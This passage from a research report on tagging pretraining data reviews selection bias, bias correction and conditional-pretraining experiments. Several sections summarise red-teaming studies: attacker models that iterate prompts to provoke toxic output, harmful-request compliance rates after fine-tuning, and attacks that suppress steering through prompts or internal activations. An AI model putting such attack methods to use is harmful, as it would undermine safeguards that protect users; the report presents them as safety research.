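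The example classifier wrongly rejected 30,000 good documents. If these and their good neighbours together number at least 90,000, then at least 60,000 correctly accepted documents are neighbours of a wrongly rejected one. If the second classifier copies every rejection, it labels those 60,000 differently from their rejected neighbours. If it accepts the 30,000 instead, it contradicts only 30,000 pseudo-labels. When training penalises both kinds of disagreement equally, correcting the first classifier's errors therefore incurs a smaller penalty than copying them.

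Neighbouring texts don't correct errors that fill a whole isolated region. If the polished articles for quack treatments resemble only one another and the teacher accepts them all, each article's neighbours have the same wrong label.

Small changes must also rarely turn good text into bad text, or the reverse. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, lists this separation between classes as a condition of the result. Factual accuracy falls far short of this condition, because changing one digit can make a true sentence about a bridge false. A classifier that learns to ignore small changes will learn to ignore that error too. For toxicity, the developer can choose changes that don't affect whether the text is toxic, such as replacing one neutral word with another.

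The survey also describes a guarantee that applies only to classifiers whose initial error is below a fixed constant. They can come within ε of the lowest possible error using on the order of d/ε² unlabelled examples, where d is the number of input features. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is about a million documents, the size of the example corpus.

### Correcting the classifier with a judged sample

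If a classifier has a consistent bias, pseudo-labelling more documents will only repeat it. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues note in *ABC-Align* (2026) that language models used as judges have such biases, for example towards long or flattering answers. They argue that removing them requires an outside source of correct labels. Their method uses prediction-powered inference, which means running the classifier on documents that people have also judged, measuring how far off it is, and correcting for that elsewhere.

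Suppose the developer wants to know what share of the corpus is good. The example classifier accepts 35% of the corpus. People judge 1,000 random documents and find 300 good ones, while the classifier accepts 350 of the same documents. The classifier's rate is therefore five percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30%. The human judgments alone would also give 30%, but the corrected estimate varies less from one random sample to the next, because the classifier's answers help account for chance differences between the sample and the corpus.

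For training, the same correction applies to the loss:

Lₙ + λ · (L_N^f − Lₙ^f)

Here Lₙ is the average loss on the n judged documents using human labels, Lₙ^f is the loss on the same documents using the classifier's labels, and L_N^f is the loss on N other documents using the classifier's labels. The bracketed terms have the same expected value, so the correction introduces no bias for any λ. A well-chosen λ makes the result less noisy.

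Some noise remains however large N becomes, because only the judged documents show where the classifier is wrong. Frankel and colleagues prove that the variance of any unbiased method of this kind can't fall below S/n, where S is the variation in the human-labelled signal that the classifier's labels don't account for.

Their own method accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. In effect, it applies only a fraction a of the correction. If B is the classifier's bias and N is very large, the best fraction is

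a = B² / (B² + S/n)

With few judged documents, the measured bias is unreliable, so it makes sense to correct only part of it. The table gives the typical error in the estimated share of good text, in percentage points, for the example classifier. The last two rows assume the developer knows the best settings.

| Method | 50 judged documents | 1,000 judged documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgements only | 6.48 | 1.45 |
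| Classifier only | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Unbiased correction | 4.25 | 0.95 |
| Partial correction | 3.24 | 0.93 |

The best fraction is 58% with 50 judged documents and 97% with 1,000, so partial correction matters mostly when there are very few judgements. In real training the developer doesn't know B or S, so ABC-Align estimates what it needs from the judged examples during training and applies the correction to each parameter update.

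Frankel and colleagues tested this on preference labels, which record which of two answers people prefer. They trained a reward model on top of a three-billion-parameter language model, keeping human labels for 5% of the examples and using a teacher model to label the rest. The table shows how often the reward model's preferences matched people's on new pairs of answers.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled, no correction | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
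| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the two kinds of label improved results with good teachers and worsened them with bad ones, while ABC-Align did best in every row. The teacher in the last row agrees with people half the time on a choice between two answers, which is no better than guessing, so the extra five points can't come from its knowledge. ABC-Align may help there by damping noisy updates, which could also explain some of the gain in the other rows. The best result also came with the second-best teacher.

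In a further experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained a whole language model directly on preferences. ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy with 5% human labels, compared with 68% for a model trained only on human labels, which used six times as many. The experiment simulated the teacher by flipping 10% of the correct labels at random, and random errors are the easiest kind to overcome. ABC-Align also beat the alternatives by 1.5 to 2 points or more on school mathematics, where a noisy reward model scored most of the answers.

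All of these experiments were done after pretraining. A developer could use the same correction to train a better classifier, then use that classifier to tag the corpus. But the correction only removes bias on average. It doesn't identify which of the 80,000 bad documents have a "good" tag, so a generator would still learn from those that remain mistagged.

Applying the correction directly in pretraining looks risky. Among 1,000 judged documents, about 80 would be bad ones that the classifier accepted. To cancel the effect of all 80,000 such documents, training would have to subtract each of those 80 with a weight of about 1,000. As with the unbiased positive-unlabeled risk, the model could keep improving its score by memorising those 80 without learning anything about the others. Frankel and colleagues' partial correction would reduce the weights, but they didn't test it on this problem.

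The judged documents also have to be a random sample of the corpus, including the bad ones. The 6,000 tags don't meet that requirement because they mark only good documents.

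## What if taggers choose which text to tag?

The calculations so far mostly assume that every good document is equally likely to get a tag, which makes the 6,000 tagged documents a fair sample of the 300,000 good ones. But people who tag text rarely choose at random. They start with sites they know, skip whatever is long or hard to judge, and mark what is obviously good. The tagged documents then differ systematically from the good ones left untagged. This is called selection bias, and it can change what a tag means even if every tag is correct.

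### What the tag comes to mean

When the propensity e(x) varies between documents, c is its average over the good ones. Only good documents get tags, so Bayes' rule gives

p(x | tag) = p(x | good) · P(tag | x, good) / P(tag | good) = p(x | good) · e(x) / c

Conditioning on the tag returns the kinds of text that taggers selected, in a mix that matches good text as a whole only if e(x)/c is 1 for every good document. If taggers pick one kind of good text at twice the average rate, it is twice as common after the tag as in good text generally. Adding more tags chosen in the same way won't change this.

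Suppose 100,000 of the good documents are formal and 200,000 are informal, and taggers mostly pick formal ones.

| | Good documents | Tagged | Propensity e(x) | e(x)/c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal | 100,000 | 5,500 | 0.055 | 2.75 |
| Informal | 200,000 | 500 | 0.0025 | 0.125 |
| All | 300,000 | 6,000 | 0.02 (average) | 1 |

Formal documents make up 33% of good text but 92% of what a perfectly trained model writes after the tag. All of the tagged output is good, but good informal text falls from about 20% of the output without a tag to 8% with it. Guidance at a strength of 2 would cut that share to 0.4%.

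The classifier inside the model also misranks documents. Its score for a document is e(x) · P(good | x), so a formal document with an even chance of being good scores 0.055 × 0.5 = 0.0275, while an informal document that is certainly good scores 0.0025. A formal document outranks a certainly good informal one whenever the formal document's chance of being good is above 4.5%. When all documents were equally likely to be tagged, the scores were too small but in the right order.

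Selective tagging also distorts estimates of the class prior, π. The usual methods treat the highest score in the corpus as c, which here gives 0.055 instead of 0.02. The resulting estimate is that 11% of the corpus is good, when the true figure is 30%. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) reports an experiment on small pictures of clothing in which three equally common classes counted as positive but one of them got more of the labels. Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative method did poorly, largely because the bias distorted the estimate of π. The method was robust when given the true value, so auditing random documents to measure π would be worthwhile.

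The prompt can reduce the bias from taggers' choices, because those choices skew only the features of the text that the prompt doesn't determine. If a prompt is clearly informal and the text stays informal, every continuation is equally likely to have been chosen for tagging, so the bias cancels out and an ideal model would write good informal text. A real model would have to learn to do this from 500 informal tagged documents, alongside eleven times as many formal ones, and it might answer a casual question in the style of an encyclopedia.

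### Learning the style instead of the standard

Selection bias can make a tag easier to learn. Suppose 200,000 of the 700,000 bad documents are also formal. The tags then carry 0.0171 bits per document, compared with 0.0105 bits when every document is equally likely to be tagged. But a model can get 43% of the 0.0171 bits by learning only that tagged documents tend to be formal.

After the tag, a model that learned nothing else would write formal text 92% of the time, and 33% of its output would be good, compared with 30% by default. The tag would obviously change the style but barely improve the quality, so a developer who read a few samples could easily mistake the change in style for success.

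### Weighting the tagged documents

A developer who knows the propensities can correct for them by multiplying each tagged document's contribution to training by 1/e(x), which cancels the e(x) in the formula. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain this by counting in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. A tagged document with propensity e represents 1/e good documents, of which 1/e − 1 are untagged. In the example, each formal tagged document represents about 18 good ones and each informal one represents 400, which restores the totals of 100,000 formal and 200,000 informal documents.

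For a classifier, their method uses the unbiased positive-unlabeled risk, but with 1/e(x) for each tagged document in place of the single factor 1/c.

Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. A standard measure of how much information weighted data contain is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 300,000² / (5,500 × 18.2² + 500 × 400²) ≈ 1,100

The 6,000 tags are therefore worth about as much as 1,100 tags on randomly chosen good documents. Two-thirds of the total weight falls on the 500 informal documents, which a large network could memorise. Weighting also increases the effect of tagging mistakes among those documents. If 25 of them are bad, bad text makes up 0.4% of the tagged set before weighting and 3.3% after.

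If the propensities are wrong, the weighted sample will still be biased. Suppose the developer believes the informal propensity is 0.005, twice its true value. Informal text will then make up half of the weighted sample instead of two-thirds. If the developer guesses half the true value, informal text will make up 80%. Bekker and colleagues show that the propensities need to be accurate only for good documents. They expect guesses that are too low to do more harm than guesses that are too high, because the bias contains the factor 1 − e/ê, where e is the true propensity and ê is the guess. This factor is 0.5 if the guess is double the true value and −1 if it is half.

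### When nobody knows the propensities

Taggers can seldom say how likely they were to pick a given document, and the tags alone don't reveal it. If few documents of some kind have tags, either that kind is rarely good or taggers rarely pick it. Bekker and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the data which explanation is right unless we assume some limits on how likely each document was to be picked.

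They assume instead that propensity depends on fewer attributes than goodness does. If taggers chose documents only by style and website, for example, a developer could divide the corpus into groups that share both. All good documents within a group would have the same propensity, so the developer could apply the methods for equal propensity to each group separately. Each group would still have to meet a further condition, such as containing some text that is certainly good.

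The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes, so Bekker and colleagues' practical method fits one model of goodness and one of propensity, using each to improve the other. On eight datasets, it almost always did better than methods that assume equal propensity. Those methods sometimes did worse than treating every untagged example as bad. But the researchers had assigned the labels artificially and specified in advance which attributes the method should use to model propensity. The propensities ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so even the lowest was 80 times the informal propensity in the example.

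The attributes that influenced the taggers must also be in the data; *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes that modelling is otherwise impossible. This is a serious problem for tags about truth. For example, someone who attended a meeting might tag an accurate account of it based on knowledge that isn't recorded in the text.

*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) assumes that goodness and propensity each follow a logistic curve (an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of features). If the two curves have different weights, the data determine both sets of weights. But the tags depend only on the product of the curves, so the developer needs some other way to tell which curve describes goodness and which describes the taggers' habits. It also seems unlikely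 that either would follow such a simple curve for web text.

Kato, Teshima and Honda, in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, aim only to rank documents by how likely they are to be good. They assume, roughly, that documents more likely to be good are also more likely to be tagged. Bekker and Davis's survey describes a similar condition, in which the clearest cases are labeled first. Its example is that diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. A classifier trained on such labels ranks documents correctly, and the developer must then choose a cut-off.

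The assumption fails in the formal and informal example, where a doubtful formal document outranks a certainly good informal one. Even where it holds, the right ranking isn't enough for a generator, which reproduces the proportions of the tagged text. Suppose half of the good documents are obviously good, with a propensity of 0.035, and half are borderline, with a propensity of 0.005. After the tag, 87.5% of the output would be of the obvious kind. A developer who knew that 30% of the corpus was good could use the ranking to tag the top 30% before pretraining. This would include the borderline good documents, along with some bad ones that look just as good.

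### Good text that nobody tags

Weighting can't help with text that has a propensity of zero, because there are no tagged documents to weight. Suppose taggers mark 6,000 formal documents and never mark informal ones. The class prior is 0.3 if 200,000 of the informal documents are good, and 0.1 if those same documents fall short of the standard. The text and tags are identical in both cases, so no method can determine from them which prior is correct.

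*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that an outside assumption can resolve this. The method uses two unlabelled collections and assumes that bad examples follow the same distribution in both. The tagged documents must be a fair sample of the good documents in the first collection, or the developer must already have a way to correct for selection. A classifier can then estimate which untagged documents in that collection are bad. Subtracting text of that kind from the second collection leaves the good text, even if it looks nothing like the tagged documents.

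This method suits problems such as email spam, one of the paper's examples, where the labelled class (spam) keeps changing while legitimate email changes slowly. A developer who wanted to recover good informal text would need a collection with the same mix of bad text as the main corpus, including bad informal text, and tags on a representative sample of that collection's good text. The developer would also need to know the share of good text in both the collection and the main corpus. If both good and bad text can change freely, learning is again impossible without more data or assumptions.

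A language model may still extend a tag to untagged kinds of text. If it has learned to represent sound reasoning separately from formal style, it might associate the tag with both and apply sound reasoning to an informal prompt. But the training data don't favor this over associating the tag with formal style alone, so the result depends on which association the network learns more easily.

### Selection in real corpora

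Automatic filters for pretraining data show how strong such selection can be. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers take a curated collection as examples of quality, train a classifier to recognise similar text, and keep the highest-scoring web documents. In effect, the curated collection is a non-random set of tagged documents.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary web pages, then applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, scored higher. Each characteristic had a small effect. Doubling local home values, for instance, raised the average score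 by one percentage point, and all the measured characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

The filter's scores agreed poorly with other measures of quality, which is stronger evidence against it. It gave similar scores to articles from news outlets with high and low ratings for factual accuracy. On essays from an English language exam, the question students answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Opinion pieces in the school newspapers scored about five points lower if they contained words such as "I" or "you". A "good" tag based on this filter would mostly have marked certain topics and a formal style.

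Newer classifiers often learn from a language model's scores for educational value, but *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can still raise its score enough to pass the filter. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a more direct check on such a classifier's training examples, keeping those that measurably improve a language model trained on them. This reduces the influence of taggers' tastes but favours whatever the performance tests measure.

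Safety filters have removed text in some dialects and on some subjects more than others. C4's developers removed every page containing a word from a blocklist. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), this removed 42% of documents that a dialect model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% fell into groups of largely sexual text, and others concerned medicine, law or politics.

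Filtering of this kind also affects the resulting model. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* compared models trained on C4 with and without further filtering by toxicity score. The model trained without it predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made prediction worse for both, especially for text about women. Prediction also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. The most strongly filtered model still produced some outputs that scored as toxic. Of these, 30.2% contained the word "gay", and human raters judged most of the highest-scoring outputs harmless.

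Replacing word lists with classifiers hasn't solved the problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. They classed about 0.03% of documents in a sample of the FineWeb corpus as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. This roughly 30-fold drop makes the 22-fold difference between formal and informal text in the example look less extreme. The comparison is rough, because some of the removed text may have had little educational value, and when native speakers checked a sample of C4 documents that the dialect classifier had picked out, they found no features of the dialect in most of them.

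*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check text for harm when a chatbot is in use. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual terms used to filter C4 accounted for 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails showed a gap in the same direction. Two human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' general error rate.

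Most of this evidence is about deleting documents. Tagging is less destructive because untagged documents stay in the corpus. But if a company adds the tag to every request, its users will mostly get the kinds of text that the taggers or their classifier selected.

### Whose judgement counts

Taggers may disagree about what "good" means when values are contested, though this report has so far assumed it has one correct meaning that they apply well or badly. Stranisci and colleagues' two annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether to remove a sentence, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance because both usually chose to keep it. Their kappa was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

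Belonging to the same community doesn't guarantee agreement either. The annotators in Deas and colleagues' study were all native speakers of African American Language. They agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text, with a kappa of 0.62. Kappa was 0.19 for whether the text was appropriate for a language model to produce, and −0.02, no better than chance, for whether it reinforced a stereotype.

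If several people use the same tag, the model learns a mixture of their standards:

p(x | tag) = w₁ · p(x | tag from person 1) + w₂ · p(x | tag from person 2) + …

where each w is the share of tags that the person produced. The fastest tagger therefore has the most influence. If one of ten people produces half of the tags, that person's standard determines half of the output, even if the other nine reject it.

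Voting removes this imbalance but selects against contested documents. Suppose three people judge each document, and each has a 95% chance of approving an uncontroversial one and a 60% chance of approving a contested one. If the tag requires all three to approve, 86% of the uncontroversial documents get it but only 22% of the contested ones. If it requires only a majority, 99% of the uncontroversial documents and 65% of the contested ones get it. Requiring unanimity keeps out more doubtful text, but it also teaches the model that good text avoids disputed subjects.

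A developer could instead use a separate tag for each group's judgement and let users choose. This reflects the disagreement more accurately, but it divides an already small set of tagged examples, leaving an average of 600 per tag if there are ten groups. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no general standard of quality exists, and that developers should document their criteria and match them to the intended use.

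Users may also want a selective tag. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote White Mainstream English but needed systems that understood African American Language. Tagging can in principle provide both, because the model can learn to understand the dialect from untagged text while the tag affects only what it writes. The developer would still have to ask the dialect's speakers, because the tags don't show whether it is missing from the tagged text by choice or by neglect.

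### Random samples and easy cases

The most reliable protection against selection bias is to draw documents at random and have people judge all of them. In the running example, finding 6,000 good documents this way means reading about 20,000. Roughly 2,000 of the good ones would be formal and 4,000 informal, the same ratio as in good text generally. The other 14,000 documents would be the bad examples that the original tags lack.

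Choosing what to read may save less work than it seems to. Suppose the biased taggers chose documents by style but read at random within each style and tagged every good document they saw. To produce 5,500 formal tags and 500 informal ones, they would have had to read about 16,500 formal documents and 1,750 informal ones. Those 18,250 documents would give an effective sample of 1,100. Taggers who read at random from all the documents would reach the same effective sample after about 3,700.

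Those taggers would also have judged 12,250 documents to be bad and recorded nothing about them. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives a medical example in which doctors test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates the chance that a person sees an example from the judgement that follows, and uses data on what people saw. A log of every document the taggers opened would show that they had read 5.5% of the formal documents and 0.25% of the informal ones, which are the propensities the weighting needs.

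Reading documents at random becomes impractical when good text is rare. If only 1% of the corpus were good, finding 6,000 examples would mean reading 600,000 documents. The developer can then sample documents that are likely to be good at a higher rate, provided the sampling rates are known. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* did this in its human evaluation, showing raters more of the outputs with high toxicity scores and weighting their answers to compensate. Every kind of text must have some chance of being selected, and very low sampling rates bring back the problem of large weights.

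Random sampling helps only if taggers can judge the documents they draw. A tagger who skips a technical argument or an account of a private meeting brings back the selection that sampling was supposed to remove. Recording "could not judge" as a separate verdict at least shows how much of the corpus this affects. Sometimes the selection is deliberate, as in Bengio and colleagues' proposal to treat ordinary sources as claims rather than facts. In either case, the tag marks good text only among the kinds that somebody was able to check.

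## What did experiments that tagged the whole corpus find?

Most of the experimental evidence on conditional pretraining comes from corpora in which a program tagged every document. This setting is easier than one with human taggers, who choose which documents to tag and can only tag some of them. The evidence shows that tags can work well when a program supplies them, but much less of it applies to scarce tags than you might expect from the headline numbers.

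### Learning from bad text without repeating it

Later work builds on a 2023 experiment by Korbak and colleagues, who trained very small models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens each. For their toxicity test, they took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. They tagged each sentence "good" or "bad" using a classifier called Detoxify, which estimated the probability that the sentence was toxic. Tagging whole documents worked substantially worse. They gave the trained model a "good" token, had it write 4,096 short samples, and scored those with Detoxify. The average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags.

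Filtering was the strongest alternative to tagging. The researchers kept roughly the best-scoring quarter of the documents and repeated them until the model had read as many tokens as the other models. This cut unwanted output almost as well as tagging did, and on Python style it did better. But on Python style and personal information, the filtered models lost more general ability than any other models, judging by how far their predictions differed from those of the much larger GPT-3. Reweighting sentences by score did little to cut unwanted output and also greatly reduced general ability.

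Maini and colleagues found a more surprising problem with filtering in experiments on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after safety training followed by unrelated training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the safety training. A model pretrained on raw web text complied 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for one pretrained only on the text that their classifier rated safest. The researchers think the second model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any. Both results favour keeping bad text in the corpus, provided the model has some way to tell it apart from the rest.

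A weakness of the toxicity result is that the researchers used Detoxify both to tag the text and to score the output. If Detoxify misses a certain kind of insult, the model can learn to write that insult after a "good" tag, and the test won't detect it. The researchers also chose the threshold for "good" partly by looking at the same scores. The experiment shows that a language model can learn Detoxify's scoring and write accordingly, but it doesn't show how people would have rated the samples.

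Korbak and colleagues also tested the models with prompts designed to provoke offensive replies. A second language model wrote the prompts, building on its most successful attempts over ten rounds. The worst prompt it found for the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. Toxicity was still rising after the tenth round, so more rounds would have raised it further.

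### The safest twentieth

Korbak later mentioned in an online comment that only about the safest 5% of sentences had received the "good" tag. The cut-off was a toxicity probability of about 0.0006, so "bad" covered a great many sentences that nobody would object to. (For the other two standards the cut-off was zero, and "good" simply meant that the program had found no violation.)

If 95% of sentences are tagged "bad", their average toxicity can be at most about 5% higher than that of the whole corpus, since 1/0.95 is about 1.05. A perfectly trained model would therefore write nearly the same mixture after a "bad" tag as an ordinary model writes by default. Korbak recalled that the models did tend to produce toxic text after "bad", though not always.

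This makes the experiment rather like sparse tagging. A marker on almost everything else gives the model little more information than a missing tag would, so in effect the researchers tagged one sentence in twenty as good and left the rest alone. The difference is that Detoxify tagged every sentence below the cut-off as good and none above it, so the text of a sentence completely determines its tag, and the tag can carry up to 0.286 bits of information about the sentence. Suppose instead that 2% of sentences were toxic and taggers had marked a random 5% of the harmless ones as good. The tag would then carry an average of 0.0015 bits per sentence, about 200 times less, even though the share of text tagged "good" would be almost the same.

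Samples from the tagged models were also less varied than those from ordinary models, though not drastically. Tagging only the safest text is probably the cause, since the safest sentences may also be the blandest.

### Steering by web address

Gao and colleagues tagged each document by putting the name of its source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the start. Neither the tags nor anything else in the training data indicated which sites were good, but the model could still use the difference between them. In one test, the researchers gave their 1.6-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a site's name in front and no worked examples. The two sites were factmonster.com, which offers trivia, and 4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts.

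| Site named before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 69.6% | 43.2% |
| 4chan.org | 53.6% | 47.8% | 66.7% | 41.1% |
| factmonster.com | 60.9% | 52.4% | 70.7% | 45.7% |

The gap of 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is large for a change of one short string, and it means that the model without a tag was not answering as well as it could. Names of sites that don't exist, invented to suit each task, also raised the model's average over ten tasks from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model gained only 0.1 points from them.

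Wikipedia's web address made the model's free writing several times less toxic, again by Detoxify's scores. It also made an ordinary model's writing less toxic, but by a smaller factor. The ordinary model had presumably seen web addresses in the middle of pages and learned roughly what they imply. A developer with few tagged examples could therefore word the tag in familiar language, so that the model starts with some idea of its meaning, whereas it would have to learn the meaning of a newly invented token entirely from those examples.

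### A warning inside harmful text

Maini and colleagues tagged only the harmful text. In every passage their classifier judged unsafe, they inserted a special warning token at random positions. The number of warnings equaled 5% of the passage's length, so a passage of 2,000 tokens got about 100. The 5% is how densely they marked each harmful passage, not the share of the corpus that was tagged. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest rate of successful attacks.

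Because the warnings appear in the middle of the text, the model learns to predict them like any other token. It should give a warning about a 5% chance of coming next in a passage it recognises as harmful, and almost no chance in a safe one. The researchers' generation procedure, Safe Beam Search, uses these predictions to choose between several candidate continuations. It extends each candidate by one token, discards the half most likely to be followed by a warning, and keeps the most probable of the rest. The user never supplies a tag, because the model's own predictions act as the classifier that steers generation.

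The procedure only compares candidates with one another, so it depends on their order and not on the exact probabilities, which could matter when tags are sparse. If taggers had marked a random 2% of harmful passages, the probability of a warning in harmful text would fall from 5% to 0.1%, but the most harmful candidates would still rank highest. A developer with a few thousand harm tags could therefore use them without subtracting one distribution from another, which conditioning on good text would require. The experiment doesn't test whether a network can learn such small probabilities accurately enough.

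### 844 features at once

Castillo and colleagues replaced the single tag with a large vocabulary of tags. They ran each stretch of text through Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into 65,536 features. A language model picked out 16,261 that were consistent and interpretable. The researchers then merged similar features and kept the 844 groups that best covered the corpus. For each stretch of text, the new model received up to 48 features that were present and up to 48 that were absent.

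The model received the features through a separate channel. One half of the network, the encoder, processes only the features, and the other half, the decoder, processes the text and can use the encoder's output. The decoder sends nothing back to the encoder, so no wording in a prompt can directly change the features. The larger model has three billion parameters and trained on about 500 billion tokens by going through a 54-billion-token corpus many times.

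To test steering, the researchers asked the models to answer ordinary questions while expressing an unrelated concept, usually a topic. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2. When steered towards loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, the larger model discussed the beef's "high liquidity premiums in international real estate marketplaces".

| Model | How it was steered | Concept | Follows the question | Fluency |
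| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional, 3B | Features from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Conditional, 3B | Features from a one-sentence description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | Prompt, after training to follow such prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3, 3B | Prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
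| Conditional, 400M | Features from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary, 399M | Small add-on trained for each concept | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |

At three billion parameters, the conditional model easily beat Pythia with a plain prompt. Pythia is an open model of similar size and training. The conditional model scored about the same as prompted Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, which were trained on over 10 trillion tokens and produced more fluent text. The highest score overall came from Pythia after the researchers trained it on the same practice conversations as the conditional model, with the concept written in the prompt. They note that this comparison favours Pythia, because its instructions had the same form in training and testing. Even so, the 3B results don't show that tagging during pretraining gives stronger control than training a finished model to follow a prompt.

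The comparison at 400 million parameters is cleaner because both models trained on the same data and have almost the same number of parameters. The conditional model scored 1.51, and the best fluent method on the ordinary model scored 0.93. Adding a concept's direction to the ordinary model's internal activity scored 1.43, but the text was gibberish, with a fluency of 0.05. These scores are good evidence that the features give control. However, the researchers report no 400M version of the trained-to-obey Pythia, so the only matched comparison leaves out the method that scored highest at the larger size.

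The concept scores are somewhat noisy. Human raters gave the same score as the language model 60% of the time and agreed with each other 54% of the time.

### Tagging early or late

Tagging during pretraining would be much less appealing if adding tags afterward gave the same control. Korbak and colleagues tested this by training models without tags for the first 50% or 90% of the tokens and tagging the rest. The average leakage score for personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. The difference was greater under attack, where the fully tagged model took ten rounds to leak as much as a late-tagged model did after the first.

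Part of this gap may come from the disruption of adding new tokens to a trained model. The late-tagged models got noticeably worse at first and needed about 100 million tokens of training to recover, a third of what the shorter run had left. In the running example, the tagged documents total only three million tokens.

Maini and colleagues report a larger contrast. After further mathematics training, the rate of successful attacks was about 8% for a model trained with the warning token in pretraining and about 30% for one trained with it only in later instruction training. But the first model was also trained on rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons, which by themselves had cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, and the second apparently was not. The early tag therefore lowered the rate by about 12 percentage points from 20.0%, and the late tag lowered it by about 9 from 38.8%. The early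 tag still did better, especially in proportion to its starting rate, but the timing of the tag can't account for most of the difference between 8% and 30%.

The features in Castillo and colleagues' model also withstood attack better than later training did. The researchers trained an attacker to write a short addition to the prompt that would suppress the concept without spoiling the answer. It succeeded for 2 of the 37 concepts that the conditional model had clearly expressed, compared with 21 of 47 for the Pythia model that had been the strongest before the attack. The timing of training may not explain this difference, because the conditional model also received its features through a channel separate from the text. Pythia received its instruction and the attack in the same text, which is a weakness regardless of when training happens. When the attacker could alter the network's internal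 activity directly, the conditional model's steering weakened about as much as that of methods applied to finished models, such as plain prompts. The researchers didn't try that attack on the specially trained Pythia.

All three comparisons favour early tagging, though none of them varies the timing alone. (Sam and colleagues varied the starting point of a whole safety package, with mixed results.)

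### What happens without a tag

Gao and colleagues' method is best known for reducing the amount of training data needed. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten tasks with no address in the prompt. An ordinary model scored 55.7 after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. The model was trained on text with addresses for the first 90% of training and plain text for the last 10%, which had worked slightly better than mixing the two throughout. The benefit appeared in models from 600 million to eight billion parameters and on three corpora. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance, although the researchers argue that results vary little between runs.

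This result looks like an exception to the rule that tags hardly change a model's default behaviour, although the model was no better at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model. The addresses seem to have helped it organise what it learned. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average of 56.7, so the benefit came from documents from the same site sharing a label, not from the label's meaning. A "good" tag provides much less of this grouping, because it puts recipes, court judgments and physics lectures under one label.

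Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested several kinds of tag in 1.5-billion-parameter models. They could not reproduce the result for addresses followed by plain text, perhaps because their data and tests were different. Addresses mixed with plain text did help, and the model matched an ordinary one while using 40% less data, but only when the test prompts included worked examples. (Results in Higuchi and colleagues' grammar experiments were also weakest with short prompts.) The tag most like "good" was a score for educational quality, and it didn't help. The model trained with it averaged 46.6 with worked examples and 45.8 without them, while the ordinary model averaged 46.7 in both cases. Supplying the top score at test time raised the 46.6 to 47.0.

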